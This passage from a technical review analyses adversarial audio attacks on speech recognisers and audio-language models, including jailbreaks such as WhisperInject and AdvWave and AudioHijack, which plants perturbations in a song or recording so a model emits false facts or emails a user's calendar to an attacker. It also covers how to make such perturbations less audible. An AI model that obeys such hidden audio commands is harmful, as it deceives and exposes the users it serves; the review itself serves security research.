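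*Mel-cepstral distance* compares only the broad shape of the spectrum. Software applies a cosine transform to each column of a log-mel spectrogram and keeps the first few coefficients, c₁ to c_D. It then averages this distance over time:

MCD = (10 / ln 10) √( 2 Σ_d (c_d − c′_d)² )

Researchers usually leave out c₀, which follows overall loudness. Speech-synthesis researchers use the measure to compare artificial voices with real ones, since broad spectral shape distinguishes one vowel from another. It suits music less well because two notes on the same violin differ mainly in fine detail that these coefficients smooth away. For the same reason, it can miss a faint extra tone that a listener would notice.

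### Scores built for speech

*STOI*, short for short-time objective intelligibility, estimates how well people would understand distorted speech. Software splits both recordings into 15 frequency bands and follows the loudness of each band over windows of about 0.4 seconds. If X is the loudness track of the original and Y that of the altered version, after some rescaling, then:

STOI = average over bands and windows of correlation(X, Y)

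Identical recordings score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

This works for speech because the loudness in each band rises and falls with the syllables, and listeners need that pattern to recognise words. A held organ note has almost no such pattern. Suppose its loudness varies by 0.1% and a perturbation adds an unrelated 1% variation. The correlation falls to about 0.1, even though the perturbation may be about 37 dB quieter than the note and fully masked. The same perturbation would leave the correlation above 0.99 in a speech band whose loudness varies widely.

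STOI also skips moments when the original speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest level, because pauses contain no words. A hiss audible only in very quiet pauses therefore does not lower the score, even though speech masks added sound least there.

*PESQ*, or perceptual evaluation of speech quality, comes from telephone engineering. It aligns the two recordings, estimates how loud each would seem to a listener, and measures the differences:

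PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 D − 0.0309 A

D is the overall disturbance, and A gives extra weight to sound that the altered version adds. The score runs from −0.5 to 4.5. Its designers chose the weights to match people's ratings of telephone speech.

PESQ is closer to a measure of audibility than STOI because it includes a model of hearing, but its scale has a known meaning only for speech. If an attacked song scores 3.2 and an attacked sentence scores 3.0, people would not necessarily find the song cleaner. STOI is even less suited to instrumental music because it estimates how well words can be understood, and instrumental music has none. Neither score can therefore be used to rank music against speech as a carrier.

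### How well the scores match listeners

Scores can also fail within speech when the type of added sound changes. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, altered 30 speech recordings in three ways: with noise, with environmental sounds such as wind or engines, and with changes to pitch or rhythm. Thirty students compared each of the 90 results with its original on a seven-point scale. The table shows how closely three measures ranked the clips in the same order as the students did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none (ignoring the sign):

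| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Changed pitch or rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum amplitude | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| NISQA, a neural network that rates speech quality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

Maximum amplitude works very well for noise but poorly for the other two types. When Duan and colleagues pooled all three, its agreement with the students' ratings fell to 0.46 and NISQA's to 0.14. But the students rated how alike the speakers sounded, so a clip with an obvious engine in the background could still get a high rating.

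In a larger study, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025), 200 volunteers wearing headphones compared altered ten-second music clips with the originals. When the volunteers chose which of two altered versions was closer to the original, agreement with their choices was 0.26 for signal-to-noise ratio, 0.32 for log-spectral distance, and 0.21 to 0.27 for three models built for speech. The best existing method, which compares the internal features of a network trained on music, reached 0.44.

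These figures probably understate how well signal-to-noise ratio works for ordinary perturbations. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks with six kinds of alteration, including pitch shifts and speed changes. Even a slight speed change misaligns the two waveforms, which sharply lowers the ratio however similar the clips sound. A fairer test for x + δ attacks would use only added sound.

Liu and colleagues also trained their own measure, which reached 0.65 on clips held back from training, a clear improvement. However, the test clips contained the same six kinds of alteration as the training clips, and all of them were music. Vadillo says in the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai* that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

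Trained measures are also open to attack. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes perturbations that change a neural network's ratings of speech quality. If an attacker optimises a clip against such a network, a good rating is weak evidence that the clip sounds good.

### WhisperInject and the claim of imperceptibility

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) presents WhisperInject, a jailbreak that uses short spoken phrases as carriers. The attack limits the maximum amplitude of the perturbation but doesn't use a model of hearing.

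The 2025 version tested three models. When the researchers simply read the harmful requests aloud, none of the models complied. With the perturbed carriers, success depended on the evaluator:

| Model | StrongREJECT | LlamaGuard | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87.0% | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.5% | 95.7% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 85.5% | 73.9% | 78.3% |

The language model GPT-4o scored answers using the StrongREJECT scheme, and the LlamaGuard classifier labeled them safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B looks the most vulnerable of the three models according to LlamaGuard, but the least vulnerable according to the human raters. GPT-4o also helped decide when each attack was finished, so the StrongREJECT results are not fully independent of the attack.

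The revision covers five models and again uses three evaluators, whose verdicts still differ widely.

The researchers also varied the perturbation budget. In the revised version, STOI fell from 0.696 to 0.591 as the budget grew, but success did not rise steadily, and the extra distortion helped the attacker little. An unaltered recording scores 1, so even 0.696 reflects a substantial change.

The 2025 version showed the same pattern on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The attack success rate stayed between 85.5% and 88.4% while the budget grew fiftyfold. The signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 7.1 to 1.8 dB, and STOI from 0.935 at the smallest budget to 0.674 at the largest.

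In one column of that version, the largest measured change was 0.42, about forty times the budget of 0.01 of full scale. The reason is unclear, but the software may have rescaled or shifted the audio before measuring it, or it may not have enforced the limit. Either way, the stated ε does not describe the clips whose distortion the researchers measured.

The 2025 version nevertheless described the perturbations as imperceptible and below the threshold of human hearing. Its own signal-to-noise figures made that unlikely. Ettenhofer and colleagues' perturbations had almost the same signal-to-noise ratio, and listeners could usually pick out the original even though the perturbations were masked.

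The listening test could not have settled whether the noise was audible. Six people took part, and three judged each clip by answering whether it sounded like "Can you tell me a positive statement?" Their instructions were to listen once and pay attention to the content. The question revealed the words and did not ask about noise.

The revised test removed the hint, and all 330 judgements were correct. The researchers also replaced the claim of imperceptibility with the weaker claim that people can recognise the words, which the test supports, at least for the two phrases it used.

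The revised version also compares three spoken phrases as carriers, using 23 harmful requests. On one model, success ranged from 73.9% to 87.0%, and on another from 78.3% to 82.6%. These percentages correspond to small counts:

| | Successes out of 23, by phrase | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20, 17, 19 | 3 requests |
| Second model | 18, 19, 19 | 1 request |

A gap of three requests could easily arise by chance. If the carriers were equally good, a difference at least as large as 20 against 17 would occur about 46% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Compared with a phrase that succeeded 20 times, another would have needed 13 or fewer successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The trial can therefore rule out only very large differences between phrases.

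In the 2025 version, the phrase "Good morning" had the lowest attack success rates on both Qwen models, at 80.6% and 71.0%, compared with 85.5% or more for the two longer phrases. The researchers suggested that a short clip leaves less room for the perturbation. That is plausible, but the phrases also differed in wording and sound. Both versions used only speech carriers, so neither trial shows how speech compares with music or rain.

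### Making the change sound ordinary

An attacker can also let people hear the added sound but try to make it seem unremarkable. Chen and colleagues did this with reverberation. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, ICLR 2025) appends a computed sound to a spoken request and shapes it to resemble a brief urban noise, such as a car horn, a dog's bark or the hum of an air conditioner.

The spoken request in AdvWave is itself harmful, and anyone can hear it. AdvWave disguises only the sound that follows. The attack is therefore less stealthy than one with a benign carrier, and its results are not direct evidence of which carriers hide a perturbation best.

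The attack succeeded 74.6% of the time on average across three models, as judged by a language model. Compared with unaltered requests, it raised the success rate from 5% to 60% on SpeechGPT, from 2% to 88% on Qwen2-Audio and from 52% to 75% on Llama-Omni. Much of the success on Llama-Omni was therefore not due to the attack, since the model often complied without it.

To measure stealth, Kang and colleagues averaged three parts, each running from 0 to 1:

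S = (S_noise + S_spectrum + S_human) / 3

S_noise falls as the added sound gets stronger relative to the original. S_spectrum measures the similarity of the two mel spectrograms, and S_human is the average rating from two annotators. The attacked clips scored 0.723, 0.712 and 0.704 on the three models, while attacks adapted from text scored between 0.23 and 0.49.

Kang and colleagues do not report the human ratings separately, and the average overall scores are consistent with a wide range of them. The mean overall score for the three models is 0.713, which a human rating as low as 0.14 could produce if the other parts were perfect. The combined score therefore cannot establish the abstract's claim that human evaluations confirmed the sounds to be indistinguishable from natural ones.

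The two annotators also knew which clip was adversarial. They heard the original, then the attacked version, and rated how likely it was that the second contained only natural background noise. They had no clip of a real car horn for comparison. Without that control, they might have rated a clip low because the horn came abruptly at the end of a sentence, or high because they were lenient towards any horn-like sound.

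Kang and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio classify the added sound and adjusted the waveform until the model labeled it as, for example, a car horn. Attackers make adversarial examples the same way, so the model could label a sound as a horn when no person would. The combined stealth score rose with this guidance for all three noises, while attack success stayed about the same. The guidance probably made the sounds less harsh, but only listeners can judge whether they resemble the intended noises.

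### What a listening test must do

To show that a change is inaudible, researchers need a test in which listeners compare the attacked clip with the original without knowing which is which. In the standard *ABX test*, a listener hears A and B, one original and one attacked, then X, a random repeat of one of them, and says whether X was A or B. If the change is inaudible, listeners should be right about half the time.

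Altered audio can pass a transcription test much more easily than a test of whether listeners notice the change. Ettenhofer and colleagues computed one set of perturbations to survive playback in a room, and listeners rated only 2% of those clips as clean but could still transcribe the speech correctly. Vadillo and Santana describe a similar result from two studies that hid commands in songs. Almost nobody heard speech in the altered songs, but a considerable share of people noticed an abnormal noise.

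In some tests, listeners judge whether two clips are identical. These tests need some identical pairs, because people who expect a difference often imagine one. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, 35 people judged 30 pairs, nine of them identical, and could replay the clips as often as they wished. The share of identical pairs that listeners call different gives a false-alarm rate to compare with their answers on the other pairs.

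How often listeners appear to notice a change also depends on the question they are asked. When Qin and colleagues tested their masked perturbations for simulated rooms, listeners called the original and attacked clips different 71% of the time, but correctly picked out the original 89% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because people who hear no difference still guess the original correctly half the time. A listener who heard the difference in 78% of pairs and guessed in the rest would score 89%.

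In the *MUSHRA* test, which Schönherr and colleagues used, listeners rate the sound quality of altered clips from 0 to 100, alongside a hidden copy of the original and usually a deliberately poor version. Vadillo and Santana point out that engineers designed the test for intermediate levels of quality and have other tests for very small flaws. MUSHRA is therefore good for ranking audible perturbations but poorly suited to showing that a perturbation is inaudible.

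A listening test must also include the kinds of carrier that the claim covers. A test with two spoken phrases supports a claim about those phrases, and even a large test of speech doesn't support a claim about music. *Dompteur* has listeners rate two sets each of speech, music and birdsong, which is better but still too few to separate the effect of the carrier type from that of the particular recording. Its researchers also chose the successful attacks with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, so the clips show the best an attacker can achieve, and a random selection would be needed to show how the attack usually sounds.

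Listeners should use headphones in a quiet room, and researchers should report the volume. Loudspeakers and background noise can mask a perturbation that would be easy to hear on headphones. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, about a third of listeners used speakers, so its figures may understate how audible the changes are.

An ABX test needs enough judgements to distinguish hearing a difference from guessing. If listeners are right in 10 of 20 trials, the result is compatible with a true rate of correct answers anywhere from about 27% to 73%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 66%, the rate Qin and colleagues found for their best perturbations, researchers need about 75 independent judgements. For a true rate of 55%, they need nearly 800. Repeated answers from one person, or about one clip, are not fully independent, so tests that include them need more judgements.

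## Length, loudness and existing content of the carrier

An attack also depends on how the model responds to the perturbation. The carrier's length, loudness and existing content affect that response, whatever kind of sound the carrier is. Much of the evidence comes from AudioHijack, the reverberation-like attack that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026.

### The AudioHijack experiments

AudioHijack is an injection attack in which a third party can alter an audio file, such as a song posted online or a meeting recording, but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. Chen and colleagues chose a 15-second carrier at random for each target response.

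The main experiment covered 13 models and ten target responses, with 100 unseen requests for each pairing. The targets included refusals, false facts and claims that the audio was empty. On average, the models produced the exact target text in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Three language models used as judges found the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of trials.

Three of the models can also operate tools such as web search and email. For these, average attack success ranged from 79% to 96%, the range the paper's abstract gives for the whole attack. The 79% comes from a two-step task in which the model had to read the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, and completed the task in only 59% of trials.

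These results are weak evidence about the effect of carriers. The main experiment had 13,000 trials but only 130 attacked clips, one for each pairing of model and target, and the carrier changed along with the target. Chen and colleagues compare speech, everyday sound and music only for distortion, not for attack success, so the study cannot show whether an attack added to music controls a model better than one added to speech.

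### Longer carriers

A longer carrier gives the attacker more places where small changes can add up. At 16,000 samples a second, a 7.5-second carrier has 120,000 samples to change, and a 15-second carrier has 240,000. An encoder like Whisper's turns these into about 375 and 750 vectors, respectively.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of carrier length on Voxtral-Mini, using speech carriers. At 7.5 seconds, the model produced the target text in at least 71% of trials for every kind of misbehaviour, and showed the intended behaviour in at least 63%. At 10 seconds, these minimums were 87% and 75%. Short carriers reduced success most for web links and tool commands, probably because a single wrong character can break them.

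Chen and colleagues suggest that a carrier should last at least about 10 seconds for an effective attack, but the length needed probably also depends on the length of the target. Roh and colleagues kept their music carriers at 25 seconds and varied the target from 2 to 32 words. The attack worked on all three carriers for targets of up to eight words, became less reliable at 15 to 20, and collapsed at 32. Three carriers are too few to locate the limit, but the trend is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that longer phrases need slightly more distortion.

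Carrier length also affects the measured success of an attack when the attacker only wants to spoil the transcript. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), which tests a two-second computed sound placed before speech, notes that word error rate exaggerates the effect on short utterances. Three invented words add 100 percentage points to the error rate of a three-word utterance, but only 15 points to that of a 20-word one.

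One study counts an attack as successful if it raises the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. On a dataset where the recogniser already had a 26% error rate, the attack succeeded on 95% to 98% of utterances at every length. On an easier dataset, longer utterances were harder to disrupt, which the researchers attribute partly to context that helps the recogniser recover. The threshold may also contribute, because three invented words add 15 points to the error rate of a 20-word utterance but only 7.5 points to that of a 40-word one.

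### Competition for attention

When an audio-language model generates a piece of text, it gives a weight to every earlier token, including those for the audio and the user's request. These *attention* weights add up to 1 and set how much each token contributes to what comes next. Chen and colleagues measured the audio's share as:

w = (1 / |Q|) Σ_q Σ_k W(q, k)

Here w(q, k) is the weight on audio token k when the model generates token q of the target response, and |Q| is the number of tokens in that response. The weight w is then averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights.

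In successful attacks, the attacked audio received more attention than the user's request. When an attack failed on an unseen request, most of the attention was on the request. This pattern could be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause, since a model already producing the attacker's text has to draw on the audio for it.

But Chen and colleagues also intervened, by rewarding perturbations that drew the model's attention to the audio. On Voxtral-Mini, perturbations computed for a single pair of requests succeeded on new requests only 18% to 65% of the time, and the reward added 11 to 33 percentage points. Perturbations computed for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time, and the reward added 1 to 14 points. Attention is therefore probably part of the cause, although training on many requests brought most of the benefit without the reward.

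Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, found the opposite shift. Their perturbations, which were meant only to destroy the meaning of the speech and had no target response, moved attention away from the audio and towards the text. The two findings are compatible, because an attacker needs the model to use the audio when inserting a response but not when destroying the audio's content. High attention to the audio is thus a sign of injection that other adversarial audio may not show.

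### A short segment in a long recording

A longer carrier helps the attack if the perturbation covers all of it. If the perturbation covers only a short segment, the rest of the recording also influences the model's output and weakens the perturbation's effect.

If a model weighted every audio token equally, a 15-second segment would receive 25% of the audio's attention in a one-minute recording and 2.5% in a ten-minute one. Models compute each token's weight by exponentiating its score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. For the segment to receive half of the audio's attention, its tokens would have to score about 1.1 (ln 3) higher than the others in the one-minute recording and about 3.7 (ln 39) higher in the ten-minute one.

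Chen and colleagues tried this on long recordings from a speech corpus, changing only 15 seconds of each. The target response was a claim that the model could not hear the audio:

| Recording | Share attacked | Target text produced | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25% | 100% | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 8.3% | 100% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 5% | 95% | 76% |
| 7 minutes | 3.6% | 82% | 73% |
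| 9 minutes | 2.8% | 78% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 66% | 58% |

In a ten-minute recording, doubling the segment from 15 to 30 seconds raised the success rate from 58% to 89%. A 15-second segment in a five-minute recording takes up the same 5% share as 30 seconds in ten minutes, but its success rate was 76%, so the length of the segment seems to matter as well as its share. All of these results come from Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and from one kind of misbehaviour.

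An attacker can also put the computed sound before the carrier and leave the carrier itself alone. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, computed one such segment to work on many speech recordings and make the model output nothing. The table shows how often it did so:

| Segment | Qwen2-Audio | Granite-Speech | Granite-Speech with beam search |
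|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

Qwen2-Audio passes about 25 vectors a second to its language model, so the shortest segment supplies about 16 vectors and the next shortest about 40. The attack never worked with the shortest segment but nearly always worked with the next. Granite-Speech uses beam search, which compares several candidate outputs before choosing one. Its default beam search settings favour longer outputs, which makes the model harder to silence.

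Smaller models need less adversarial audio. Ma and colleagues note that 0.64 seconds of it had been enough to silence a medium-sized Whisper model. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* reports that about 0.4 seconds still worked on two of the smallest Whisper models, even at a quarter of the amplitude that earlier work had recommended. The attack worked best at the start of the recording. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

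The 10-second minimum for AudioHijack and the 0.4 seconds for Whisper measure different things. Silencing Whisper only requires making it generate one token, the marker that ends the output, whereas AudioHijack has to control a whole sentence.

An adversarial segment placed before the speech does not have to override any words while it plays, but the carrier does little to mask it. Its energy is also concentrated in less time, so a 0.64-second perturbation is nearly 14 dB stronger than one with the same total energy spread over 15 seconds. A signal-to-noise ratio for the whole clip would not show this difference.

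### Loudness

Turning up a whole recording, perturbation included, keeps the ratio between carrier and perturbation the same. Carrier loudness matters when the limit on the perturbation does not rise with it.

*WaveGuard* (2021), a study of adversarial audio detection, includes perturbations of up to 500 steps on the 16-bit scale (maximum 32,767) and describes them as fairly perceptible. A 500-step perturbation is 36 dB below the peak of a full-scale carrier, but only 16 dB below the peak of a carrier that reaches a tenth of full scale. A quiet carrier, like a quiet passage, thus gives the attacker more influence but makes the change easier to hear. Vadillo and Santana found that the carrier's intensity affects how people perceive a perturbation, so they sorted their recordings into three intensity levels.

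A relative limit of −36 dB would allow 500 steps with the louder carrier but only 50 with the quieter one. If the quiet carrier is a turned-down copy of the loud one, this limit makes the attack equally hard with both.

Results from Zhang and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the carrier's level matters. Their perturbation gave a recogniser built on HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder, a word error rate of 193%, which fell to 59% when they halved the perturbation's amplitude without recomputing it. For a carrier x and perturbation δ, x + δ/2 is half of 2x + δ, so halving the perturbation has the same effect as doubling the carrier's amplitude, apart from overall volume. A carrier 6 dB louder would thus have cut the error rate by more than two thirds. An attacker would normally recompute the perturbation for the louder carrier, so the drop in practice should be smaller.

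Extra loudness also stops helping once an attack nearly always works. *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) attacked three kinds of system, raising the perturbation budget until success approached 100% on each. Attacks on keyword spotting needed the smallest perturbation and attacks on speech transcription the largest. Larger budgets also helped little in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*. Differences in carrier loudness should therefore matter most when the budget is small or the target is hard to attack.

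### Speech already in the carrier

A recogniser gives one transcript for a clip, so the words already in a speech carrier compete with the attacker's. Random noise does little to remove them. On audiobook speech, Zhang and colleagues found that noise 15 dB below the carrier raised the average word error rate of nine recognisers from 2.5% to 3.4%, while an adversarial perturbation about 16 dB below the carrier raised the average to 61%. The attack had used the encoders of two of the nine to compute the perturbation, but error rates on the other seven still ranged from 20% to 64%.

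To override speech, a perturbation has to fit the particular sounds in the carrier. Zhang and colleagues shifted the perturbation in time, so that the same sound fell on different parts of the speech. The HuBERT recogniser's error rate fell from 193% to 14%, close to the 10% that random noise of equal energy produced. Moving such a perturbation to another carrier would probably have a similar effect, unless the attacker had computed it to work on many carriers.

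Even when an adversarial segment is computed for many recordings, its success depends on the speech that follows it. Ma and colleagues trained their silencing segment on English audiobooks and tested it on Qwen2-Audio with recordings in five languages. It silenced the model on 100% of the English recordings but only 74% of the German ones.

They also computed segments meant to work on some speakers and not others. One silenced the model on 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced it on 85% of English recordings and none of the French ones. Each test placed the same segment before the speech in every recording, so the difference must come from the recordings. This is unusually clean evidence that a carrier's content affects success.

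### Filtering the carrier

Reverberation consists of many delayed, weaker copies of a sound. An attacker can imitate it by passing the carrier through a short filter h, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones:

x′(t) = Σ_s h(s) x(t − s)

For a steady sound, this multiplies the carrier's amplitude at each frequency by a fixed factor, H(f). In decibels:

level after = level before + 20 log₁₀ |H(f)|

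A filter changes the level at a given frequency by the same number of decibels however loud the carrier is. If H(f) is 1.4, the level at f rises by about 3 dB for both a shout and a whisper, whereas an added perturbation of fixed size changes the whisper far more. Unlike added noise, a filter cannot create sound from digital silence, apart from a short tail after a sound stops, so the attack depends on what the carrier already contains.

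AudioHijack applies a different filter to each short stretch of the carrier and then restores the original average level. Chen and colleagues compared this with two ways of adding noise, on five recordings of each type:

| Average signal-to-noise ratio | Speech | Everyday sound | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, limit on each sample | 9.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 14.7 dB |
| Added noise, penalty on total energy | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB |
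| Filtering | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB |

For added noise, the gap between speech and music is 4.8 dB. Chen and colleagues scaled all the clips to the same peak range, but speech usually has less average power than music with the same peak. If the perturbations under the sample limit were equally strong for both, this gap means the music had about three times the average power of the speech.

With filtering, the three carrier types are within 1.5 dB of each other, as expected if the perturbation rises and falls with the carrier. Music has a 0.8 dB advantage over speech, with five clips of each. This is weak support for Chen and colleagues' claim that music is the ideal carrier because its reverberation hides the change.

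They also found the smallest mel-cepstral distance with everyday sounds and suggested that frequent silences were the reason. This makes sense for filtering, which leaves silent passages unchanged. It does not explain why everyday sounds also had the smallest distance with added noise, which should change silent passages the most.

The filtering row uses a reverberated copy of the carrier as its reference. In *AdvReverb*, the ratios for speech were 19 to 30 dB against reverberated copies but below −4 dB against the original recordings, so the difference between the adversarial audio and the original carrier had more power than the carrier.

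*AdvReverb* also includes a listening test, in which 30 people rated how likely each clip was to be a noisy adversarial example. The ratings were summarised by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when listeners wrongly accept attacked clips as often as they wrongly reject clean ones. Guessing gives 50%. The rate was 6% to 7% for added noise with simple limits on size, 28% for noise below the masking threshold, and 33% for reverberation. Listeners were often unsure about the clips with reverberation, even though the waveforms had changed so much.

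### The size of the token vocabulary

SpeechGPT, the one model that largely resisted AudioHijack, showed the behaviour the attacker intended in only 15% to 42% of trials, depending on the target. Chen and colleagues explain this resistance by the model's small vocabulary of audio tokens, an explanation that depends on how much control each token gives the attacker.

With fewer codebook entries, each one covers a larger region of the possible encoder vectors, so more perturbations have no effect. Any change that crosses a boundary between regions also makes a bigger jump, and the attacker loses fine control over the model's input. A token from SpeechGPT's vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits, compared with 14 for a token from a vocabulary of 16,300, which is roughly the size the other discrete models use.

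Coarse tokens do not make a model robust in general. Zhang and colleagues changed nearly every token that one speech tokenizer produced, with an error rate of 99.9%, compared with 56% for random noise of equal energy. They computed the perturbation using that same tokenizer, which favoured the attacker. The same attack reduced the similarity between HuBERT's final vectors for clean and attacked speech to 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. SpeechGPT gets its tokens from a HuBERT encoder. A small vocabulary may therefore make a model hard to steer towards an exact sentence while leaving it easy to confuse.

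Other attackers have steered SpeechGPT more successfully. AdvWave reached 60% success, and *Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes searching over tokens and then converting them back into sound. Both attacks start from openly harmful speech and aim for any harmful answer, which is easier than making the model produce a chosen sentence from a benign carrier. To isolate the effect of vocabulary size, researchers would need to train versions of one model that differ only in the number of tokens.

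### Comparisons that mix these properties

In several comparisons of carriers, length or loudness varies along with the sound itself. For example, the spoken phrases in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* differed in length.

*AdvReverb* controls for length by cutting songs into segments as long as the speech samples. It reports that music hides perturbations better than speech and suggests this is because the songs are full of high-energy melody while speech has more silence. That explanation combines loudness with the pattern of sound over time. AudioHijack equalises the peaks of the clips when comparing distortion, but music still has more average power.

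A better comparison of speech and music carriers would use recordings of equal duration and average power, with the same target and perturbation limit. Speech would still have pauses that dense music lacks, but those are characteristic of speech, whereas an attacker can change the volume of any recording.

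## Speech, music and everyday sounds compared

The main published comparisons do not fully follow that design. Some researchers measured how large a perturbation each carrier needed, while others measured how often the attack worked or what listeners noticed. The carrier's length, its loudness or the attacker's target often changed along with the kind of sound. Early and later results also differ on whether speech or music is easier to attack.

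### Speech and songs in 2018

When Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, speech was an easier carrier than music. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below the carrier's peak for speech, but only 20 dB below it for a five-second clip of classical music. Relative to the carrier, the perturbation for music was about 3.5 times larger in amplitude. The attack on music also took more computation, with 20,000 optimisation steps compared with at most 5,000 for speech.

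Another of their results suggests a reason. A perturbation more than 45 dB below the carrier was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe a spoken phrase as nothing at all. Deleting words took about a fifth of the amplitude needed to produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner use this to explain why longer speech recordings are easier to attack. The attacker can silence the unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly spell out the target. Instrumental music has no speech sounds to keep, so the attacker must create all of them.

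On DeepSpeech, at least, obscuring the words in a speech carrier was easier than the rest of the attack, although Schönherr and colleagues considered those words an obstacle.

The 11 dB gap does not isolate the effect of the carrier. A better loss function alone lowered the average perturbation for speech from −31 to −38 dB, although the resulting clips worked reliably only with a simpler decoding method. The speech recordings varied in length, while the music clips all lasted five seconds. Carlini and Wagner ran no listening test, and a louder perturbation under an orchestra could be harder to hear than a quieter one during a pause in speech.

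In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues attacked a Kaldi recogniser using only songs. They chose songs mainly because so many people play them on radios, phones and video sites. They downloaded 26 and hid 12 commands in them, such as "Echo, open the front door". Kaldi assigns a speech-sound label to each short frame of audio. The team altered part of each song until its labels nearly matched those of a spoken command, while limiting how much each sample could change.

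Kaldi recognised every word of the commands in more than 200 altered songs. The average signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 14 to 18.6 dB, depending on the command, which means the perturbation's amplitude was between 12% and 20% of the song's. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a perturbation of less than 4%, which should be too slight to notice, but their figure is a share of the song's power.

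Some listeners did notice. Yuan and colleagues asked 204 people online to listen to the altered clips and report anything abnormal:

| Genre | Had heard the song before | Noticed something abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Soft music | 13% | 15% |
| Rap | 41% | 23% |
| Popular | 32% | 26% |
| Rock | 33% | 28% |

No listener made out a word of a hidden command. Yuan and colleagues conclude that soft music is the best carrier, although masking should make rock better because it usually fills more of the spectrum and has fewer quiet moments. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since few listeners knew the soft songs and the rest could not compare them with the originals. But listeners noticed less in rap than in rock or pop, even though rap was the most familiar genre.

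The survey cannot settle the question because all the clips were altered, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Qin and colleagues' listeners reported noise in 19% of clean speech clips, so the 15% for soft music could consist entirely of false alarms. Rock recordings often contain deliberate distortion, which could produce more false alarms. Playing 26 clips of about 20 seconds takes nearly nine minutes, yet the survey took five or six. Many participants must have skipped parts of the clips, and they could have missed the hidden command, which occupied only four or five seconds in the middle of each.

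Yuan and colleagues also played altered songs through loudspeakers and recorded them on a phone. They used much stronger perturbations for this test, with a signal-to-noise ratio below 2 dB, and Kaldi recognised 60% to 96% of the words. Between 59% and 68% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the song, though most of those who heard noise blamed the loudspeaker or a radio-like effect. The strength of the perturbation therefore mattered much more than the genre.

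### Simple music, dense music and conversation

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, studied why some adversarial clips made to fool one speech recogniser also fool others. They report that conversational speech is harder to attack than music, and that simple music is easier to perturb than music with many elements. This is a general observation from their tests, and they give no success rates for these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

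An attacker may have to give up concealment to make clips work on commercial recognisers. Guo and colleagues used Kaldi to compute clips from 20 carriers, with "turn off the light" as the target, and tested them on services from Baidu, iFlytek and Alibaba. They added random noise during the computation to make the clips more robust. Without it, the perturbations were almost inaudible, but only one or two of the 20 clips worked on each service. At the most successful noise level, 11 or 12 worked, but the noise completely covered the carrier, so the choice of carrier could not help hide the attack.

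As noise increased, the success rate fell from about half the clips at a moderate level to none at a higher one, then rose to its peak. Guo and colleagues suggest that some noise makes the attack more robust, while more noise destroys the context that speech recognition depends on. Each level was tested with one batch of 20 clips, so some of the pattern may be chance.

Their ranking of music looks at odds with masking, because dense music hides more added sound. But the same energy that hides a perturbation from a listener also competes with it in the model. Suppose the masking threshold in one frequency band is g decibels below the carrier, and the perturbation is in phase with the carrier. The loudest hidden perturbation then raises the level in that band by:

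rise = 20 log₁₀ (1 + 10^(−g/20)) dB

In the earlier worked case, the level can rise by 4.4 dB for the 70 dB noise, where g is 3.5, and by 2.8 dB for the 70 dB tone, where g is 8.4. The formula does not include the carrier's loudness, so although louder music hides a stronger perturbation, the model's log-mel input changes by no more than before if g stays the same.

The attacker gains most in a nearly empty band close to a loud one. If the carrier is at 20 dB in a band where a neighbouring tone raises the masking threshold to 30 dB, a hidden perturbation can raise the level by 12.4 dB. Simple music has more empty bands than dense music, but many of them are too far from any note for masking to help. Under a fixed amplitude limit, simple music should therefore be easier to attack than dense music, but the perturbation should also be easier to hear.

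Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not cover conversational speech, which also has plenty of gaps. The obstacle there may be the carrier's own words, because if the recogniser transcribes them along with the attacker's command, the output no longer matches the intended transcript.

### Everyday sounds added to speech

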